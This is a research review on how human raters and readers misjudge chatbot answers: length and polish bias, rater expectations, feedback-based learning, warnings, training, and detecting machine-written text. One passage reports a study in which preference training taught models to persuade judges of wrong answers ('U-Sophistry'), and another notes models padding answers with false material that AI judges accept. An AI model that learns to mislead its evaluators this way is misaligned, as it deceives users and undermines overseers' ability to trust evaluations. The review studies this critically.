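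Closer analysis of the researchers' votes supports this more charitable reading. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, also accounting for how much each answer contained that the other didn't and for several features of the citations. The preference for length then disappeared. Answers one standard deviation longer won 1.2 percentage points less often, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Researchers preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations overall.

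Hou and colleagues found a very different result in a smaller set of 169 comparisons by annotators who had PhDs or were working towards them. An extra standard deviation of length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points. But every comparison was between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis didn't control for which model wrote each answer. If one model's answers were both longer and better, the estimated effect of length would include the effect of quality. The annotators did read with some care, since they penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

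### Whether expertise or time removes the effect

The difference between the two voting sites suggests that experts rely less on surface features, but the sites also differed in their questions and models. The researchers could easily open the cited papers and had trained for the task, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from knowledge and how much from checking. Feeling knowledgeable doesn't seem to be enough. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on each topic, and those who rated themselves above 50% were no better calibrated than the rest. Their discrimination was 60%, compared with 58% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

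Expertise should help most with errors that only a specialist would look for. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on a Polish exam for members of the National Board of Appeal. GPT-4.1's written judgment looked almost like a professional's, yet every model scored zero in the category for legal provisions. The study warns that such text could mislead non-experts into thinking the law in it is correct.

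Experts can also take shortcuts when judging answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists tested a system that answers questions about scholarly work. They were strict about numbers and technical detail, but only one deliberately checked whether the citations were correct. The others noticed wrong citations by accident, if at all.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, looked more closely at how careful readers misjudge chatbot answers. Three academic researchers judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Two more researchers judged the answers independently, then analysed the first group's scores and comments. All of them were experienced academics in communication and technology, but not specialists in most of what the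 chatbots were asked about.

The evaluators tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, and they seldom objected to irrelevant material. Asked about a bus passenger's rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but Gemini's answer was not proportionally better. In the last round, the questions mentioned things that don't exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education, and the evaluators had to report errors. Gemini correctly said that the charter didn't exist, but then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made in this area, and none of the evaluators objected to the list.

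Their standards also shifted from one answer to the next. One answer about a train journey got the lowest relevance score from one evaluator, a middling score from another and the highest from the third. When asked to rate correctness, depth and relevance separately, the evaluators often merged them into a general impression. The study had only three evaluators and no comparison group, and it didn't vary the length of answers while keeping their content the same. It gives a plausible account of how surface features sway careful readers, but it can't show how often this happens.

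Oliveira and colleagues think that evaluators relied more on surface features as the material became denser and took more work to check. That may well be right, but the rounds also used different questions and forms. None of these studies gave some raters more time than others with the same answers, so they can't show whether extra time would remove the effect.

### What raters expect of the model

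Raters may also favour an answer because of what they have heard about the chatbot. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Before starting, each person read a page about the model. A third of them read an accurate description, and the rest read a description of a stronger or weaker model than the one they would use.

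Before starting, people who had read a description of a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.8 among those who had read about a weaker one. The gap narrowed but didn't close after they used the model. The quality of their work depended on which model they actually used, and the description had no measurable effect on it. On the acronym task, though, people who expected a strong model submitted answers closer to its wording.

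The paper's main claim is that people changed their opinion of a model because it beat or missed their expectations, not because of how good the work was. This doesn't necessarily mean they judged the work badly. Someone who expects a good model, gets one and judges it perfectly will not change their opinion, so quality needn't predict the change. The measure of quality was also noisy, which can hide a real relationship. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better.

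The gap that remained after use is better evidence, since it shows that a description can affect ratings even when people have tried the model. This effect could be mistaken for an effect of polish. If a well-known chatbot also writes well, raters who seem to be rewarding its writing may partly be rewarding its name. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity from raters or measuring their expectations beforehand.

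### How raters' errors spread through preference training

Raters' errors do more harm in preference training when different raters make the same error. If one rater picks the wrong answer because they are tired and another because they misread the question, such mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. A liking for polish that many raters share doesn't cancel out, so the reward model learns it along with their other preferences.

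Suppose that raters pick the right answer 80% of the time when two answers are equally polished, and the more polished answer 60% of the time when two are equally correct. In log-odds, the first preference is a score difference of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and the second is a difference of about 0.4. If the two effects add up, an unpolished right answer scores about 1.0 higher than a polished wrong one, and training favours the right answer.

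On a harder subject, raters might pick the right answer only 55% of the time. Being right then adds 0.2 to an answer's score, while polish still adds 0.4, so a polished wrong answer scores higher than a plain right one. A mild, constant preference for polish can therefore do little harm on easy questions and a lot on hard ones, where users most need help.

More raters wouldn't solve this. On the harder subject, a single rater chooses the polished wrong answer about 55% of the time. If 101 such raters voted independently, the majority would choose it about 85% of the time.

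In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on preferences in the standard way and had people judge the models' answers before and after training. The judges assessed answers to questions about long reading passages and to programming problems, with between 3 and 10 minutes for each. Training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and by 18.3% on the programming problems. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", because nobody asked the models to mislead anyone.

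The experiment is direct evidence that training on approval can make errors harder to catch, but it doesn't show that polish was responsible. A model could also learn to argue more skilfully for a wrong answer or to choose more convincing evidence. The time limit also matters, because people who could run a program on many test cases would have been much harder to fool. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo studied one surface feature, assertiveness, and found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback increased it disproportionately in models' answers. Zhu and colleagues later found, as Wen and colleagues had, that raters missed more of the plausible wrong answers after preference training, but the cause was again uncertain.

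Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for overconfident explanations. One is preference training, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has committed to an answer, it writes whatever best fits that answer, which makes the explanation sound certain. If the second is the main cause, even a model never trained on human preferences would write overconfident explanations. The way to separate the two is to compare models before and after preference training, as Wen and colleagues did.

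Developers also use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people. Three general-purpose models that Hou and colleagues tested favored longer answers on the set of 169 comparisons, by 6 to 11 percentage points for each standard deviation of length. An instruction meant to counter this preference changed at most 3% of their decisions. But Skywork, which was trained specifically as a reward model, showed no reliable preference for length, so raters' preference for length doesn't necessarily carry over to a reward model.

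In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B got 45% of a set of factual questions right. When it judged its own answers, it accepted 63% without seeing the reasoning and 91% with it. Of the stronger judges, GPT-4o accepted about half either way, and DeepSeek-V3.1 became much stricter once it saw the reasoning. These are older models too, but the contrast suggests that how easily fluent reasoning sways a judge depends a lot on the model.

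AI judges can also overlook errors that people catch. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared human and machine marking of answers to medical exam questions in Poland. Human annotators tended to reject an answer with an important error, even if the error was in unnecessary material, while AI judges tended to accept it if it included the expected information. A model trained with such judges can therefore pad its answers without being penalized, even when some of the padding is false.

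### A bias or a sensible economy

Raters may rely on surface features because checking takes too long. If an annotator is paid £1 per comparison, and judging by impression takes two minutes while checking the facts takes twelve, the annotator earns £30 an hour by judging on impression and £5 by checking. If nobody ever finds out which judgments were right, judging by impression is the obvious choice. The specialists who didn't look up citations may have made a similar calculation.

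This explains why raters don't check, but not why they favour polish rather than choose at random. One reason is that a rater who can't tell which of two answers is correct loses nothing by choosing the one that reads better. The rater is right about which answer reads better, and the vote does harm only when a developer treats it as a judgement about the facts.

Another reason is that polish is sometimes informative, as in the earlier example of an old and a new chatbot. Raters who mostly compare different chatbots could learn to judge by polish, then keep doing so when both answers come from one chatbot. Without feedback, they might never discover the mistake. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that an adviser that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time when they got no feedback.

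Steyvers and colleagues' results are harder to explain as a tie-break, because participants estimated the probability that an answer was correct instead of choosing between two answers. Their estimates went up when the explanation was longer. But the researchers paid them a fixed fee and never told them that length was unrelated to correctness. Outside the experiment, someone who can give detailed reasons often knows more, so participants could reasonably have assumed the same here.

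To test whether raters are biased toward polish or only use it to save effort, researchers could prepare polished and plain versions of the same answers, tell raters that a coin toss had decided which version they would see, and pay them for accurately estimating the probability that each answer was correct. Raters who only used polish to save effort would then have no reason to give the polished versions a higher probability, even if they couldn't check anything. If the polished versions still received higher probabilities, by 5 or 10 points on average, that would be a bias. Making the answers effortless to check wouldn't be enough to settle the question, since even a biased rater will reject an answer after seeing proof that it's wrong.

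The economy explanation also predicts that raters will rely less on polish as the reward for being right goes up or checking gets quicker, at least for answers they could check with some effort. If a tenfold bonus led them to check many more answers but left the advantage of polish unchanged among the answers they didn't check, both explanations would be partly right. Developers could then improve their data by paying raters to check, but would also have to make competing answers look alike wherever checking was impractical.

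## Whether people can learn to judge machine answers better

Raters who never find out which answers were right have little reason to stop rewarding polish. Spence's employers corrected their beliefs because they saw how their workers turned out, and a short training with feedback taught Unkelbach's participants to distrust text that was easy to read. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether people can learn from an AI's mistakes in the same way. Most people in one experiment learned a great deal within ten minutes, but many in the other kept believing an adviser that was always wrong unless somebody told them the correct answers.

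### Fifty answers with immediate feedback

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each judge 50 answers from an AI. Coloured dots moved across the screen for a second, then the AI named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence as a percentage. The participant decided whether the AI was right, was told immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgement. Watching the dots didn't help, because there were always equal numbers of each colour. Participants could beat chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

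The AI was right half the time, but it expressed confidence differently to each of four randomly chosen groups. The overconfident version typically reported 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so even an answer given with 60% confidence was almost certainly wrong. Participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. In those last ten rounds they also accepted 92% of its right answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. Overall, the share of their judgements that were correct rose from 55% to 87%. People learned about as well when the AI was underconfident, or when its confidence wasn't skewed either way.

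The fourth version was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident. Participants given this version improved only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them failed to learn the pattern, meaning they were right at most 60% of the time over the last twenty rounds. Fewer than 15% did that badly in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which each person has two numbers in mind. One is baseline trust, b, which is how far the person believes the AI whatever it reports. The other is a weight, w, which is how much the AI's reported confidence matters to that person. If the AI reports a confidence of c, the person thinks it is right with probability v, where

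log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The logarithms convert probabilities to a scale on which 50% is 0 and 90% is about 2.2. Once the person learns whether the AI was right (1) or wrong (0), both numbers change in proportion to the surprise:

new b = b + r × (outcome − v)

new w = w + s × (outcome − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

Here r and s are learning rates, which can differ between right and wrong answers. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner originally developed the rule to explain Pavlovian conditioning.

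The average participant started with b at about 0.6 and w at about 0.7. If the AI reported 90% confidence in an answer, this person would give the answer an 89% chance of being right. If the answer turned out to be wrong, the surprise would be 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. After the overconfident AI's errors, the average learning rates were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so b would fall to 0.19 and w to 0.60. The person would then give another answer at 90% confidence an 82% chance of being right instead of 89%, and one at 50% confidence a 55% chance instead of 65%.

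So far, the person has mostly become warier of everything. Now suppose the next answer, also at 90% confidence, is right. The learning rates after right answers were 0.29 and 0.55, so this time the weight changes more, from 0.60 to 0.82. The person again gives answers at 90% confidence an 89% chance of being right, but now gives those at 50% confidence only 56%. Two rounds of feedback have widened the gap between confident and unconfident answers from about 25 points to about 33.

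Changes in baseline trust raise or lower belief in every answer, so they can improve calibration, but people need a change in the weight to tell right answers from wrong ones. By the end, baseline trust among people with the overconfident AI had fallen to −1.9, and their weight had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9. On average, the model matched 75% of participants' individual decisions, so it is a good but incomplete summary of how they learned.

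### From a number to a way of writing

Participants in this experiment used a number as their cue and read no prose. Anyone who knew what the number meant could have been right 97% of the time. Polish is almost no help in judging which of a single chatbot's answers are right, so readers would have to learn to ignore it. None of the experiment's four versions required participants to learn to ignore a cue.

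The best evidence that readers could learn to ignore polish may come from the people who failed to learn the reversed version, in which confident answers were more likely to be wrong. They began by treating confidence as a good sign, but by the end the average weight they gave it was 0.01. On average, they had stopped being swayed by confidence, which would be the right response to polish. But this is only an average, and people who had given up and were clicking at random would produce the same figure.

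Li and Steyvers' model also suggests how readers could unlearn a preference for polish. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time, whether or not an answer is polished, but a reader expects 85% of polished answers and 55% of plain ones to be right. Polished answers will then be right 15 points less often than the reader expects, and plain ones 15 points more often. Both surprises lead the reader to give polish less weight, until they expect 70% of each kind to be right.

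This would be slow, because a single outcome reveals very little. Even someone keeping careful records would need the outcomes of nearly 40 polished answers to clearly distinguish a 15-point shortfall from bad luck. The reader also needs some plain answers for comparison. If a chatbot writes everything equally well, its users can learn from feedback to trust all its answers less, but they can't learn that polish is a poor way to choose between them.

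### An adviser that was always wrong

Jones and colleagues studied trust in an adviser rather than in a cue. In each of their four experiments, participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

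The adviser was right in all of the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched to its answer. The table shows the results for the first three experiments.

| Fifth conversation | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
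|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, participant unsure | 95% switched | 61% switched |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, participant unsure | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, participant sure and right | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, participant sure and right | 38% | 48% |

Experiment 3 is the most useful of these because the researchers decided at random who would learn the correct answer after each conversation. The last question was the one the participant had been most confidently right about, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. People who had received feedback followed the adviser with the good record 67% of the time, against 21% for the one with the bad record. People who had received no feedback followed the adviser with the bad record slightly more often, 48% against 38%. There were only about 100 people in that group, so the difference could easily be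 chance, but there is no sign that they had learned which kind of adviser they had.

Feedback made some people easier to mislead. When the reliable adviser was wrong for the first time, 67% of those who had received feedback gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had received none. The feedback had sensibly led them to trust the adviser more overall, but they had no cue to tell them which answer to doubt. Users of a very accurate chatbot may be in the same position.

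In Experiment 1, the adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of people, even though they had been told the correct answer each time. They had only four corrections to learn from, compared with fifty in Li and Steyvers' study, which may partly explain why the result looks much worse. If Li and Steyvers' average participant saw four wrong answers in a row, each at 90% confidence, their belief in a fifth would fall from 89% to 50% under the model. This comparison is rough because the learning rates come from a different task, but it suggests that people in the two studies may have been learning at similar speeds.

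People who got no feedback still resisted some errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, which were mostly about questions they felt sure of, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right, but only 48% when it was wrong. Yet people who had rejected its wrong answers didn't trust it less on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

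If so, people who follow the common advice to test a chatbot on a subject they know well may catch its mistakes there without becoming more careful with answers they can't check. Participants who rated their own knowledge more highly did better on the initial questions but were no harder to talk out of their answers.

Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer. With feedback, 25% followed the hint if earlier hints had been right, and 6% if earlier hints had been wrong, so feedback changed how much people relied on a source even when there was no writing to judge. Conversations were more persuasive overall, at 42% compared with 17% for hints. But a conversation adds arguments and replies to questions as well as fluent prose, so the difference can't be attributed to polish.

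In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared language models with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. The first time participants disagreed with their adviser, the language model persuaded 83% of them and the human adviser 50%. Over the next few conversations, an accurate record did little to raise trust in the language model, but errors lowered it. People seem to trust a language model at first and need to see it fail before they trust it less.

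The researchers didn't pay participants for being right, and the adviser argued for wrong answers because it was instructed to, which isn't how chatbots usually go wrong. More importantly, the experiments varied the adviser's accuracy but not the quality of its writing. Neither this study nor Li and Steyvers' shows directly that people can unlearn a preference for polish.

### What everyday use teaches

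Jones and colleagues point out that the feedback in their experiments was far better than most users get. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they struggle to notice its mistakes. They may wait years to learn whether financial or dietary advice was sound. If a job application fails, the chatbot's advice is only one of many possible reasons. Some questions about history, politics or personal relationships never get a definite answer.

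Programmers get faster feedback when code won't run, but code can also run without crashing and give the wrong result. If a payroll program rounds tax incorrectly, the error may go unnoticed until someone complains. A programmer who learns only from crashes will become good at predicting crashes, but may trust code too much just because it runs.

People who notice only some of a chatbot's mistakes can become worse at judging its answers as they gain experience. Suppose 20 of its 100 answers are wrong but the user discovers only 5 of them. The chatbot will seem to have been right 95% of the time, which is 15 points too high, and more experience of this kind will make the user surer of that figure. If polish also makes errors harder to notice, most of the 5 will be in clumsily written answers, and the user will conclude that well-written answers are especially reliable.

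People also tend to see results only for the advice they take, whereas Li and Steyvers' participants learned whether the AI had been right even when they rejected its answer. If the councillors take the engineer's advice and limit buses to 12 tonnes, they won't find out whether the bridge could have carried 18. Someone who wrongly distrusts a chatbot and stops using it won't discover the mistake either.

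Learning also gets harder as chatbots improve, because users have far fewer mistakes to learn from, though they also have less to lose. Li and Steyvers' AI was wrong about 25 times in 50 rounds. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time makes 5 mistakes in 50 answers, and a user who checks one answer in ten will find about one mistake for every hundred answers received.

### Confident people who turn out to be wrong

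People often quickly lose trust in someone who turns out to be overconfident. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. When the witness made no mistake, students found one who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted some uncertainty. This reversed in the two versions where the witness was wrong about when a thief had left the victim's room. Jarrett (2007) reports in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* that an uncertain witness who made the mistake was as likely to bring a guilty verdict as a confident one who didn't.

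In a second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They favoured the confident witness until they learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they favoured the less confident one. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney interpret such results as showing that people assume confidence is a good guide until they have evidence about a particular speaker, and then judge whether that speaker was confident only when there was good reason to be. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults did this but children of five and six didn't, although the children did pay attention to confidence and accuracy separately.

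In *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), Sah, Moore and MacCoun had 184 people guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with prizes for accuracy. Each participant got advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%, and for the first five photographs they were either always right or always wrong. Participants saw the person's actual weight after each of these five. Confidence made accurate advisers more credible, but confident advisers who were wrong got low ratings. Readers may likewise assume that a polished answer is a good one, but they will drop that assumption only if they get evidence of how good the answers are.

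In a second study, where feedback was either unavailable or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in buying the records of more confident advisers. Misplaced trust in an adviser can therefore persist, because people who are impressed don't pay for the information that would correct it.

The same thing could happen with a polished chatbot. The reader in the earlier example, who skipped checks because they underestimated the harm errors could do, won't discover that misjudgment without checking. Sah and colleagues tested confidence rather than polish, but a reader who takes polish as a sign of competence has the same reason not to check.

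### Why a general warning isn't enough

A warning takes much less effort than practice with feedback, but readers usually can't tell from it which answers to doubt. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a warning on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Roughly half read a short text about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it. The others read only a general introduction. All then worked on eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, half of which were wrong.

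Students who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group. But they also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19%. Overall, they were right about 57% of the time, and the other group about 63%. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors, as general scepticism does in the worked examples. But the study is too small to rule out a real benefit. The data are compatible with the text cutting acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 27 percentage points or raising it by as much as 13.

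Taking more time may not have helped either. Students who took longer to decide whether to use ChatGPT's suggestions rejected more of them, both the right ones and the wrong ones.

Peters and Scharlau got a similar result with image classification. They gave people AI advice that got worse as the experiment went on, and urged some of them to be sceptical. Urging scepticism didn't improve people's performance and tended to make it worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, an article from TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study.

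Puppart and Aru mention an earlier experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a short warning that the AI did worse on data unlike the data it had learned from reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. The warning may have helped because it told people when to be careful. Being told that an AI "often invents load standards" is more useful to a reader than being told that it "sometimes makes mistakes".

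Warnings also affect people who already trust the AI too little. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors made 30 diagnoses with advice from a simulated AI. After each one, they learned the correct diagnosis and then rated how much they trusted the AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A general warning would help doctors when their trust is high and probably harm them when it is low.

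Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the AI give reasons why its answer might be wrong when a person's trust was high, and reasons in favour of it when trust was low. Across their experiments with doctors and members of the public, this reduced wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI by up to 38%. Forced pauses also helped people accept fewer wrong answers, but didn't reduce how often they rejected right ones. People had to report their trust after every problem, because the researchers couldn't estimate it well enough from behaviour. The method also helps people while they are making a decision, which is different from teaching them to judge better without help.

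### Whether training carries over and lasts

Longer courses have had some success. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), French pupils aged 13 to 15 took a two-hour workshop on how language models work, how they fail and how to check their answers. Two days later, these pupils and others who hadn't attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question to ask it for each problem, but half of these questions left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer.

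The pupils who had attended the workshop used 52% of the poor questions unchanged, compared with 67% for the others. When they did use one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at adjusting their judgement of an answer to the quality of the question, and their final answers scored modestly higher. They had practised on other kinds of task in the workshop, so at least some of the skill carried over to a new subject.

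The researchers assigned pupils by class, according to the school timetable. They also left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the second session and 19 pupils who didn't finish, so the two groups may have differed for other reasons. An incomplete answer is also easier to spot than a polished wrong one. The study didn't measure whether pupils could check facts against outside sources.

People can still be misled by convincing mistakes even after a much longer course. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each doctor diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three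 of the cases.

Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, and untrained doctors might have done worse.

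The evidence for many other courses is weak. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, note that evaluations of AI training for teachers mostly rely on self-reports, knowledge tests or interviews, which reveal little about what teachers then do. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), adults who learned about language models by playing the part of one reported knowing more about AI than a comparison group did. But what the pupils in Clerc and colleagues' study said about their own understanding didn't reliably predict how they handled the chatbot.

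Knowing how a language model works is different from knowing when it has made a mistake, and feeling knowledgeable may even be a bad sign. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

Knowledge from a course doesn't always carry over, even to a broader test of the same subject. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees in a robotics programme improved on the quizzes at the end of each unit, but their scores on general tests of AI literacy didn't clearly rise. The first of the two groups had only 12 or 13 trainees, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

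There is even less evidence about whether better judgement lasts. Li and Steyvers tested people in a single sitting, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. What people learn can also go out of date before they forget it. Someone who spends a month learning which kinds of question a chatbot gets wrong may have to start again when the company releases a new version, which will probably make fewer mistakes but may make them on different kinds of question.

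## Whether readers can rely on recognising machine style

Readers' knowledge of a chatbot's mistakes can go out of date with the next version, so some use a simpler rule and distrust anything that sounds machine-written. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. About 4% of the reviews suggested that a machine had written the book, rising to 35% for books about generative AI. These reviewers complained more than other dissatisfied readers about shallow content and poor presentation. They may be a small minority, since the book that attracted the most accusations still averaged 4.1 stars.

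This looks like the relearning that the vigilance view predicts, because smooth, formulaic prose used to count in a writer's favour and now sometimes counts against them. But distrusting such prose helps only if readers can recognise machine writing, and if machine writing is wrong more often than human writing. In two of the reviews, the accusation of machine writing was only a criticism of style, because the books were from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

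### Telling who wrote a text and telling whether it is right

Someone who recognises machine writing almost perfectly can still be a mediocre judge of accuracy. In a hypothetical case, chatbots write half of all memos on a subject, and 90% of the human memos and 70% of the machine ones are sound. A reader recognises 93% of the machine memos and wrongly suspects 3% of the human ones. Asked to choose the sound memo from a pair in which only one is sound, this reader picks the one that seems human, or guesses if both seem human or both seem machine-written. The reader chooses correctly 64% of the time.

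If chatbots were as reliable as people, a reader who rejected memos in machine style would do no better than a coin toss at picking the sound one. If 97% of the machine memos were sound, the reader would pick the sound memo only 37% of the time, because they would keep rejecting the better source. For many everyday questions, the best chatbots may already be more reliable than the average person who writes about them. Recognising machine style also doesn't help a reader choose between two answers from the same chatbot.

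In the bridge example, the councillors would have been right to distrust the memo that sounded like a chatbot, but only because the consultant had never seen the bridge. If the engineer had also used a chatbot to tidy up the English, both memos would have sounded machine-written, though only the consultant's would have been wrong.

Some accusations in Dibia's sample were based on better evidence than style. Reviewers of one herb guide reported that its author didn't exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants. The wrong photographs would be a reason to distrust the book whoever wrote it.

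### Who can recognise machine writing

Early research suggested that almost nobody could recognise machine-written text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, had 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind people write for job applications, dating sites and Airbnb. In the three main experiments, participants correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written the text 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Paying them for accuracy didn't help, and neither did telling them after each judgement whether they had been right.

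Participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would explain, because they shared some wrong ideas about how machines write. They were 5% more likely to call a text machine-written if it had grammatical problems, but such texts were actually 15% less likely to be. They also associated long words and unusual word pairs with machines, although both were more common in human texts. They gave too little weight to repetition, which was a good cue. Repetitive texts were 47% more likely to be machine-written, but participants were only 8% more likely to call them that.

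A simple rule based on whether other readers found a text repetitive or nonsensical would have correctly identified whether a person or a machine wrote it 59% of the time, so the texts contained some usable evidence. Jakesch and colleagues then selected machine texts with the features that people associate with human writers. Participants judged 66% of these to be human, compared with 52% of the texts written by people.

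Those models were much weaker than today's, and few of the participants can have had much practice with chatbots. Practice seems to make a large difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to read 60 articles. Half came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and GPT-4o wrote the rest from the same titles and subtitles. Five of the freelancers often used language models for writing or editing. Without training or feedback, they identified an average of 92.7% of the machine articles and mistook 3.3% of the human ones for machine writing.

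The other four didn't use language models, or didn't use them for writing. They caught 57% of the machine articles but also mislabelled about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, which is close to guessing. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.4. They treated fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of a machine and thought people were more likely than machines to write grammatically. The frequent users knew that people make more grammatical errors than models do, and they looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament".

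The five frequent users read 240 more articles in later experiments, some by newer models and some that the researchers had disguised. Across all 300 articles, the group's majority vote was wrong only once. But this doesn't show how common the skill is, because there were only five readers, and the researchers found one excellent reader among their first recruits and then looked for others with a similar background. The human articles also came from professional publications, so false accusations could be more common for students or people writing in a second language.

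Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, conclude from 2,318 judgements that people can't reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news. Participants rated fragments on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human, and the average ratings for the two kinds were almost the same. This conflicts less with Russell and colleagues' earlier study than the main findings suggest. Loth and colleagues tested the general public, and the inexperienced readers in the earlier study did no better. Loth and colleagues' participants also saw short fragments instead of whole articles, and moved a slider instead of writing a paragraph to justify each decision.

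*Can Humans Tell?* is also weak evidence about human texts, because machines had written about 98% of the fragments. If the judgements followed that mix, only about 46 were of human writing, and the comparison could miss a difference of almost 0.3 standard deviations. It would still rule out average performance near that of the five frequent users, but not a modest ability to recognise machine writing. The reported numbers also don't quite fit together. If 1,054 people had each judged at least 5 fragments, as the paper states, there would have been more than 5,000 judgements.

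People can also learn to recognise machine writing when they get feedback on who wrote it. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o continue Czech texts in the same style and showed 254 people each continuation beside the original one. People who got feedback after each pair picked out the human text 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who got none. Without feedback, people were wrong more often than right when they felt most certain. Feedback may have worked in this study, and not in the one by Jakesch and colleagues, because comparing two continuations of the same text is easier than judging one text alone.

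Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also used mostly pairs of texts. Their 19 annotators, who all worked with language models and read texts in their native languages, correctly told human from machine text 87.6% of the time across nine languages. But the annotator who judged single tweets in Arabic dialects was right only 50.1% of the time.

| Study | Readers | What they judged | Result |
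|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 4,600 participants | Single self-descriptions | 50–52% correct |
| Russell and colleagues | 5 frequent users of language models for writing | Whole articles, half by GPT-4o | Caught 93%, wrongly accused 3% |
| Russell and colleagues | 4 people without that experience | The same articles | Caught 57%, wrongly accused about 52% |
| Loth and colleagues | 1,054 participants | News fragments, about 98% by machines | No detectable difference in ratings |
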